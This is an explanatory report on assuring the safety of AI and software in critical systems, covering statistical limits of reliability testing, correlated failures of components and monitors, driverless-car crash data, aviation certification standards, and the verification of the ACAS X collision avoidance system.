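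The two sides are closer on control systems than their language suggests. Dickson says he would find the claims much more reasonable if they concerned rough estimates of failure rates, and Ammann defends bounds that hold relative to a model. Bridge builders already trust models of steel and concrete within a tested range, but they use generous margins and can learn from a long record of failures, which a new perception network does not have.

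Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how far AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help with modelling, whereas Ammann expects it to speed up both. The huge proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 support the claim that AI will help with proofs. But those proofs are about compiled code, which a formal model can describe almost completely, so they are weak evidence that AI will help to model a wet taxiway.

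### What Safeguarded AI has built

Ammann directs the largest test of her view, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

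In November 2025, the programme cancelled its machine-learning part while still selecting a team, and widened the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million meant for machine learning went to tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build software components with machine-checked proofs of their security properties, in eight-week sprints. This moves the early work towards systems where the gap between model and reality is smallest.

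Work on stochastic systems continues. The active projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* include ULTIMATE, Giacobbe's project on supermartingale certificates, and Alessandro Abate's project on certifying AI agents. Several other theory projects have closed.

For physical systems, the programme has adopted a modelling language that Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed in the Netherlands in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. It extends Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur. In this language, tokens can carry data, events can happen after random delays, and quantities can change continuously with noise. The programme's notebook, published by Ink & Switch, demonstrates the language and an open-source editor, Petrinaut, on gas deliveries, a truck fleet and a chip factory.

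One of these models exposes a fault without probabilities. A supplier sends more nitrogen after every 8 units a customer draws, but some nitrogen boils off. If enough boils off, the tank runs dry before the count reaches 8, no order goes out, and production stops for good. A program can find this deadlock by listing every state the net can reach, but this method requires finitely many states. The notebook describes formal guarantees for models with continuous states and random dynamics as an open research problem. It offers simulation for those models, and warns that simulated runs may not represent the real world.

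Ink & Switch also develops software for the programme. It wrote in its Manifund funding request, *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, that given the timetable and the goals, "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome".

### Comparing predictions with failures

Part of the dispute can be tested. Engineers could publish a failure probability and the model behind it before a system enters service, then count failures in operation. If the predicted rate is one failure in 10,000 runs, there should be about ten in 100,000 runs, and forty would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. Collecting these comparisons across many systems, including those where the prediction was wrong, would show how often the models' bounds hold and in which fields.

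The perception studies above don't provide this evidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues left even tests in hardware simulation to future work, and Peper and colleagues used simulated systems. Many of the experiments in earlier sections simulated the controller with the same equations used in the proof, which checks the mathematics and the code but not whether the equations describe the real system.

For very rare failures, engineers can check the model against more frequent events that precede them. In the halving system, noise of 0.1 should carry the state more than halfway to the edge about 13 times a day, while noise of 0.15 would do so about 3,400 times. Engineers could tell from one day's log which noise level is right, probably without a failure occurring. Such a log would give no warning of the one-in-a-million strike, because a vehicle about to be struck behaves like any other.

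## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

Counting failures in operation requires no model, so it avoids the dispute over assumed probabilities. But the rarer failures have to be, the longer the count takes. Two papers from 1993 argue that for the most critical systems, the count would take too long to be practical.

### Three billion hours

A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft each flying a few thousand hours a year for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

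Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the 3/n bound. That is 340,000 years on one unit. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system only just met that stricter target, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

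Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result from Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

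This argument assumes, among other things, that the failure rate stays constant, which makes testing easier. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate varied during a flight, testers would need a separate estimate for each phase.

Another premise is that nobody changes the program. In practice engineers repair the faults they find, and reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so the repaired program must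 again run without failure before engineers can trust it.

It is easier to dispute the premises that testing is the only evidence, that few units are available, and that those units run no faster than real time.

### Evidence from before the test

Bayes' rule can combine test results with any good reasons an engineer had to trust the system before testing, but it requires a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate. When no failures occur, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses two standard choices, a flat prior and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013, an engineer needs 275 million miles without a death under the flat prior and 176 million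 under the Jeffreys prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineer states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply this to a company that aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident of success. The worst prior gives probability 0.9 to a car that exactly meets the goal and 0.1 to one just worse than human drivers. The odds in favour of the better car start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death they are

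9 × exp((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n)

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 69 million miles of testing. If the company is only 10% confident at the start, it takes 476 million miles.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death would raise the distance the company needs from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior would then give the better car a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest they allow. A death is so unlikely with such a car that it would be strong evidence for the worse one. The 1.6 billion figure therefore depends on a lower limit that nobody can measure. Even without a death, no number of miles can support a claim better than the company's original goal, because the stated belief doesn't specify how likely lower rates are.

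For an airliner, prior confidence doesn't reduce the required testing enough. An engineer who is 90% confident that a system is 100 times better than the target still needs about 750 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years on one unit. For 10,000 hours to be enough, the engineer would have to be almost 95% confident already, and the test would add almost nothing.

So nearly all the confidence has to come from other evidence. A development method's good record gives little confidence. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and the engineer had no prior opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only an 11/12 chance that the next product will succeed. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify. A proof can justify strong confidence in the code, but doubt about whether the proof's model fits the world still limits the prior.

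### More units and faster tests

Ten thousand units running continuously would accumulate three billion hours in 34 years. The roughly 6,000 A320-family jets covered by Airbus's 2025 announcement, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 140 years. These hours come from aircraft carrying passengers, so the evidence would arrive only after the software had been approved for use. All the aircraft would also have to keep the same software throughout.

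A fleet can still limit the risk by growing slowly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at one stage supports a prediction about the next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet with no failures so far a 91% chance of completing another tenth of its past mileage without one. The approach suits a service that can tolerate some risk of failure at each stage, but it is a weak basis for carrying airline passengers.

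Systems that act rarely can be tested faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives one input a day could complete the necessary tests in 1.3 years. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it saves time only if the tests run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten units to be tested at once, but cheap computing has removed that limit for small programs. A million simulated copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, and rare-event simulation could further reduce the computation needed.

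The weak point is the simulator. If it omits a fatal situation that arises once in 100 million hours, the real failure rate is at least ten times the target, however many simulated hours pass without a failure. Engineers would need about 100 million hours of real operation to encounter the omitted situation once.

### Two parts that fail together

Splitting the target failure rate between a component and its monitor seems to avoid such large tests. If each fails once in 100,000 demands, about 300,000 failure-free tests of each would support that figure. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in ten billion demands.

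The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both fail) = P(component fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the component has failed)

If the monitor fails on 1% of the demands that the component fails on, the two fail together once in ten million demands, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. A test of the whole system would probably not reveal this. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. The chance of seeing no joint failure in a century of testing would be more than 90%.

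Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and every program was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent.

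Some pairs were much worse than that. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on 0.3 inputs on average. The Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup.

Programmers made some of the same mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written independently can fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each fails on one input in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates would give one joint failure per million inputs. The actual rate is 1% × 0.1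 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and were written mostly by inexperienced students. Supporters of the multi-version approach criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A second version can still be useful, but the result shows that engineers cannot calculate its benefit by simply multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed experiments now that language models write programs cheaply. Lower cost does not make the versions more independent, and versions from one model may well contain the same mistakes.

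For a learned component, engineers need to know how often the run-time monitor misses the component's own errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues added such a monitor to TaxiNet. By their accuracy figures, it missed about three quarters of the network's errors in distance and about two thirds of its errors in heading. This is only slightly better than chance, since a monitor that rejected the same share of images at random would have missed 82% of the errors.

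Operational logs often lack the detail for this calculation. If a log records only that a monitor was wrong four times, nobody can tell whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after braking also does not prove that the car needed to brake, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, which again requires a model.

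Multiplying probabilities is sounder when one of them is the chance that a safety gate with a proof has faulty code, because that doesn't change from one demand to the next. If the component fails once in 100,000 demands and the gate has a 1% chance of being faulty, the two fail together at most once in ten million demands on average, even if a faulty gate fails whenever the component does. The component's failure rate must be the one expected if the gate is faulty, because one misunderstanding could cause faults in both. The gate's chance of being faulty must also include the chance that assumptions about sensors and brakes are wrong. Reaching one in ten billion with the same component would require 99.999% confidence in the gate and all its assumptions.

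### What driverless mileage shows

The safety requirement for road vehicles is weaker than for aircraft. The death rate with human drivers is 1.09 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about one death in 3.7 million hours, 270 times the airliner target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million failure-free miles needed to show that their death rate is no higher than this. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths, but that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes.

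Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
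| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to 3 Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. The data are therefore strong evidence that this fleet has had fewer injury and serious-injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same streets.

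Waymo made the comparison itself, but used crash reports that it must file with the federal government and that outsiders can check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, and counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough. The requirement is 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one, and about 580 million with two. The "serious injury or death" row cannot substitute for a result on deaths, because a system could cause few serious crashes but an unusually large share of them could be fatal.

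The results also don't extend to motorways, which the comparison excludes, or to heavy snow, which its cities don't get. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles takes about 11 million hours. Even with no failures of the relevant kind, that would support a failure rate of about one in 3.6 million hours, which is still 280 times the airliner target.

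### After a software update

Waymo's figures pool many software versions, so engineers have to start counting again to make a claim about a new version alone. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet switched to one new version and crash rates stayed the same, it would have to drive roughly the following distances to support these claims.

| Claim about the new version | Miles needed | Time |
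|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 4 million | 1 week |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 14 million, if none occurs | 4 weeks |
| Fewer deaths than the 2013 US rate | 275 million, if none occurs | 16 months |
| Injury crashes have not doubled since the last version | 24 million | 6 weeks |
| Serious-injury crashes have not doubled | 1.4 billion | 7 years |

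The first three rows use 95% confidence, and the last two allow a 5% chance of each kind of error. A lower injury rate than that of human drivers is easy to confirm because the difference is so large. A loss of safety between versions is much harder to detect, and for the most serious harms, the next update will be released long before there is enough data to detect one. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety process to decide whether to release a version, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

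Engineers would like to reuse some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this for unchanged software in new conditions. In its example, a car has driven safely in winter and will now be driven in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence in the safety claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Weather records can support the belief that summer is no worse, but comparable evidence about a retrained network is harder to find.

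Past improvement is not a safe guide either. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 times Waymo's test cars handed control to a human driver over 51 months. After correction, some of the models predicted these frequent events well. But if the latest update had made the cars much worse, the models' predictions would not have reflected it until the next failure.

Updating a component can also change how well its monitor works, even if the monitor is unchanged. Suppose a component fails once in 10,000 miles and its monitor catches 99% of the failures, so one failure in a million miles goes uncaught. Retraining then removes 90% of the component's failures, all of which the monitor would have caught. The component now fails once in 100,000 miles, but one failure in a million miles still goes uncaught, so the monitor now catches only 90% of failures. Multiplying the new failure rate by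 the old 1% miss rate would give one uncaught failure in ten million miles, a tenth of the true rate.

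## Whether certification accepts a probabilistic argument

Authorities must decide whether to approve a new version before engineers can observe enough failures to estimate its failure rate. For software, most authorities stopped asking for a failure rate decades ago and instead examine how the developers specified, wrote and checked the program. This suits deterministic code, but it leaves no obvious place for a proof that a component fails with a probability of at most one in a million.

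### Random failures and systematic failures

Safety engineers classify failures by their cause. One class is random hardware failures, such as a relay corroding or a capacitor aging. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way, but across thousands of parts these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers measure and use to calculate the risk of the whole system.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in a specification, a design or a program. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, and every copy of the product contains the same mistake, so a second copy gives no protection. Grosvenor and colleagues report that shared software faults are the main concern about how redundant units could fail together in digital control systems for nuclear plants. The established defence is to use units of different designs.

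The failures of a stochastic software component fit neither the random hardware class nor the systematic class. Suppose a flow-matching policy commands a dangerous turn once in a million draws. No part has worn out, and the code may sample exactly as specified, so there may be no faulty line to repair. The component has a failure rate, as a relay does, but the rate comes from its training and is the same in every copy.

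Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two copies of a stochastic component the way they do for independent hardware, because a situation that is hard for one copy is also hard for the other, even if each makes its own random draws. The same is true of separately written programs.

### Airborne software and formal proofs

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise it. Engineers first judge the worst effect a software failure could have, which sets the software's level from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At level A, the developer must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it.

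DO-178C states that engineers cannot use a software level as a failure rate in the aircraft's safety calculation, even when the software meets the objectives for that level. The standard contains no general ban on random behavior, but a test based on a requirement needs an expected result, and a component that samples its output has only an expected distribution. In practice, this favors deterministic components. The standard also allows software to have a lower level if an independent monitor, developed to the higher level, catches its dangerous failures. Engineers can use this rule when they put a safety gate in front of a learned component.

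DO-333 supplements DO-178C with what Scott and colleagues call official guidance on using formal methods in certification. It lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs, on three main conditions. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the analysis must be sound (it must never report a property as true when it may be false), and the developer must justify every assumption.

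These conditions allow a property such as "the probability of failure within an hour is at most 10⁻⁷", but they rule out some of the tools for checking it. For example, value iteration with the traditional stopping rule is not sound, although interval iteration is. A statistical estimate with 95% confidence is closer to a test result than to a proof. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because every transition probability in the model is an assumption that someone has to justify.

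### Rules for machine learning

SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The committee is now writing a process standard for machine learning, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International (2025).

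In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a new target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a study of what it lacks for reinforcement learning, which produces many random policies. The page also describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That description blurs a distinction that matters for certification, since the errors of a deterministic network such as TaxiNet are hard to predict but not random.

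Regulators' documents on AI are mostly non-binding concept papers and roadmaps. EASA comes closest to asking for a probability in its 2024 concept paper. It asks applicants to state numerical bounds on how much worse a trained model may perform on new data, a claim much like a PAC guarantee, and to monitor whether inputs stay within the intended operating conditions. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. The FAA fielded its first AI system for managing airspace in September 2026, but Grosvenor and colleagues note that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

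### Industrial and nuclear rules

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, makes the clearest distinction between random and systematic failures. Hardware has to meet a numerical failure rate for each safety integrity level. For software, the standard lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. At every level above the lowest, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults. The standard does allow for statistical evidence in one annex, which covers how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim about existing software.

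The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards suffice, extra methods can fill the gaps, or no adequate methods are known. It also describes non-AI supervisors and backups that could limit an AI component. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements, and the committee later started work on a specification, TS 22440.

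The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses probabilistic models to calculate the risk of whole power plants, but it has been much more reluctant to use them for software. In Regulatory Guide 1.152, on computers in reactor safety systems, it declined to accept numerical reliability goals as the sole means of meeting its rules. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the Commission's 2024 assessment of AI said that it expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The assessment lists rare inputs and the lack of any independent way to tell whether an output is correct among the problems with learned components. In 2026 the Commission proposed Part 57, a rule for microreactors that anticipates autonomous operation but is not yet in force.

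### ACAS X, a random model behind a fixed table

The collision avoidance system ACAS X shows how a probabilistic design can meet certification rules written for deterministic software. Like TCAS II, the system it is meant to replace, it tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that such rules are hard to get right because sensors are noisy and differences in how pilots and aircraft behave make an aircraft's future position hard to predict.

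The designers of ACAS X started from a Markov decision process (MDP). *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) describes an early version. A state consists of the height difference between two aircraft, their climb rates, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. The other aircraft's climb rate changes randomly every second, with a standard deviation of 180 feet per minute. After a first advisory to climb or descend, the pilot starts to comply with probability 1/6 in each second, so there is a 16% chance that the pilot does not respond within ten seconds.

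The designers gave each outcome a cost c, with a high cost for a near collision and lower ones for raising an alert or reversing an advisory. A computer then worked backwards over the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet:

Cₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (minimum over a′ of Cₜ₋₁(s′, a′))

This is the recursion from model checking, with costs in place of failure probabilities. The aircraft carries only the resulting table. In flight, a program finds the entries nearest to the current state, interpolates between them and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The probabilities influence the numbers in the table, but the program never draws a random number, so the same tracked state always produces the same advisory and every test has an expected result.

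### Model checking the table

von Essen and Giannakopoulou ran the table against the random model and computed the probability of a near collision. From the worst starting state it was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always obeyed at once, it fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times less. Both figures are for aircraft already on a collision course, so neither is a failure rate per flight hour.

The analysis also exposed a gap in the design, caused by the choice of costs. With less than 12 seconds to go and a height difference below 100 feet, the table sometimes recommended nothing even though a near collision was likely. The model checker found that the highest probability of reaching such a situation, from any starting state, was only 0.3%.

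A table with a finer grid but the same costs unexpectedly produced fewer alerts and more near collisions. The optimisation minimises total cost, and more precise information allowed it to reduce that total by issuing fewer alerts at slightly higher risk. A proof that the table is optimal is therefore weak evidence that it is safe unless the costs are right.

These figures depend on approximations as well as on the assumed probabilities. The average probability of a near collision was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a medium grid and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on the finest one. A simulation of nearly 39 million encounters, which needed no grid, estimated it at between 2.48 and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% probability. The grid made the risk look higher here, but the researchers did not prove that it always does. The model also replaces normally distributed accelerations with a few fixed values, none larger than 1.73 standard deviations.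 Normally distributed accelerations would exceed that limit about 8% of the time. The probability of very rare events depends heavily on these extreme values, so the 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ figure is less trustworthy than the averages.

### A proof without probabilities

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) left out the probabilities. They worked with the ACAS X development team on a later version. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the safe region, the positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They define a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They used the proof program KeYmaera to prove that no near collision occurs if each advisory meets its formula. The proof covers continuous motion and every pilot response within stated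 limits on delay and acceleration. The proof doesn't use the table, so it remains valid when the designers change it.

They then checked the formulas at all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to respond, they found about 15 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another was. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advisory is provably safe, so not all of it was proved safe.

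One counterexample can be checked by hand. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet in about 22 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 feet per second. The other is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they pass with more than 1,000 feet between them. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after rising about 155 feet, while the other descends 1,111 feet and ends up 67 feet below it. The designers traced this advice mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and began to improve that estimate.

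The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line, that neither aircraft turns, and that their positions are known perfectly. It also assumes that the pilot follows one advisory indefinitely, although ACAS X would have corrected its advice later in many of the counterexamples. The comparison did not cover states between grid points, where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point.

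The 2.3% gives equal weight to every grid point, however often aircraft reach that state, so it is not a probability. Model checking weights states by their estimated likelihood, but those estimates may be wrong. The hybrid-systems proof needs no weights, but it doesn't show how much a counterexample matters. An authority needs both the proof and model checking to learn where the logic can fail and how often.

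### How authorities approved ACAS X

The approval rested mainly on other evidence. According to EUROCAE, the second volume of RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018) describes the algorithms in enough detail for manufacturers to implement them in various programming languages. Manufacturers must reproduce the specified behavior but do not have to defend the MDP. The corresponding standard for uncrewed aircraft does not discuss how the designers optimized the tables, according to its GlobalSpec entry.

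The FAA's approval rules took effect in February 2020. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains that the FAA classes a missing or incorrect advisory as hazardous, so the software must meet level B of DO-178C. But because pilots can also look out of the window and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, the FAA accepts higher failure probabilities than it usually does at that level.

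In Europe, the argument compared ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, with the existing system, TCAS II version 7.1. EASA stated that the two had been shown to be equivalent in European airspace. The supporting work included EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which used fast simulations of encounters. FlightGlobal reported that aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh over 5.7 tonnes have been allowed to use either system since 10 March 2025.

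The authorities accepted a probabilistic argument about the function of ACAS Xa, but not about its code. Maggard lists a better "risk ratio" among the system's advantages. This ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, and the estimate depends on a model of how aircraft encounter each other. Deterministic code then had to implement the logic under the usual process rules.

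AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that no airline had yet put the approved ACAS Xa into service. A manufacturer expected it to enter service between 2035 and 2040, because only entirely new aircraft types will need it. Congress may speed this up after the collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. The airliner's TCAS II warned of traffic about 20 seconds before the impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses these instructions near the ground to limit nuisance alerts.

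*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports simulations by accident investigators in which ACAS Xa gave its warning eight seconds earlier than TCAS II. The two systems have the same altitude limits, and lowering them to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Both systems could meet every objective for their code and still stay silent below the current limits, because their requirements specify it. It took a probabilistic comparison to show how much those requirements increase the risk.

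### The case for and against probabilistic proofs

The best reason to accept probabilistic proofs is that a stochastic component has a failure rate whether or not regulators require it to be stated. A proved bound on that rate can be entered into the failure calculation for the whole aircraft, unlike a DO-178C level. Requiring determinism would not help, because a developer could fix the random seed and submit the same policy without making it safer.

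Authorities already accept simulations, which can miss rare sequences of events that a proof covers. Both depend on the same kind of assumptions about pilots and aircraft, so an authority that accepts the simulation has little reason to reject the proof because of those assumptions. The authority also does not need to trust the large program that produces the proof, because a small verified checker can confirm the proof certificate.

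The main objection to a probabilistic argument is that a developer can influence the result by choosing the assumptions. In the ACAS X study, the assumption about pilots alone changed the worst-case figure 30,000-fold. An assessor can inspect code line by line but has no comparable way to confirm that pilots respond with probability 1/6 each second, especially in emergencies too rare to have produced much data.

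Doubt about the model can also matter more than the bound itself when the bound is very small. Suppose a proof gives a failure rate of one per billion hours, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes the true rate one per 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, eleven times the proved figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible modelling error, so a more precise proof from the same model would barely reduce it.

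That objection is decisive for the most critical functions but much weaker for less critical ones. Airliner rules allow roughly one failure in 100,000 hours when the effect is "major" but not hazardous. An authority could accept a probabilistic proof for such a function if the developer justifies the probabilities with data, uses a sound solver and monitors the assumptions in service. A hundred units running continuously would complete 300,000 hours in about four months. If none failed, the test would support the required rate with 95% confidence, without relying on the model.
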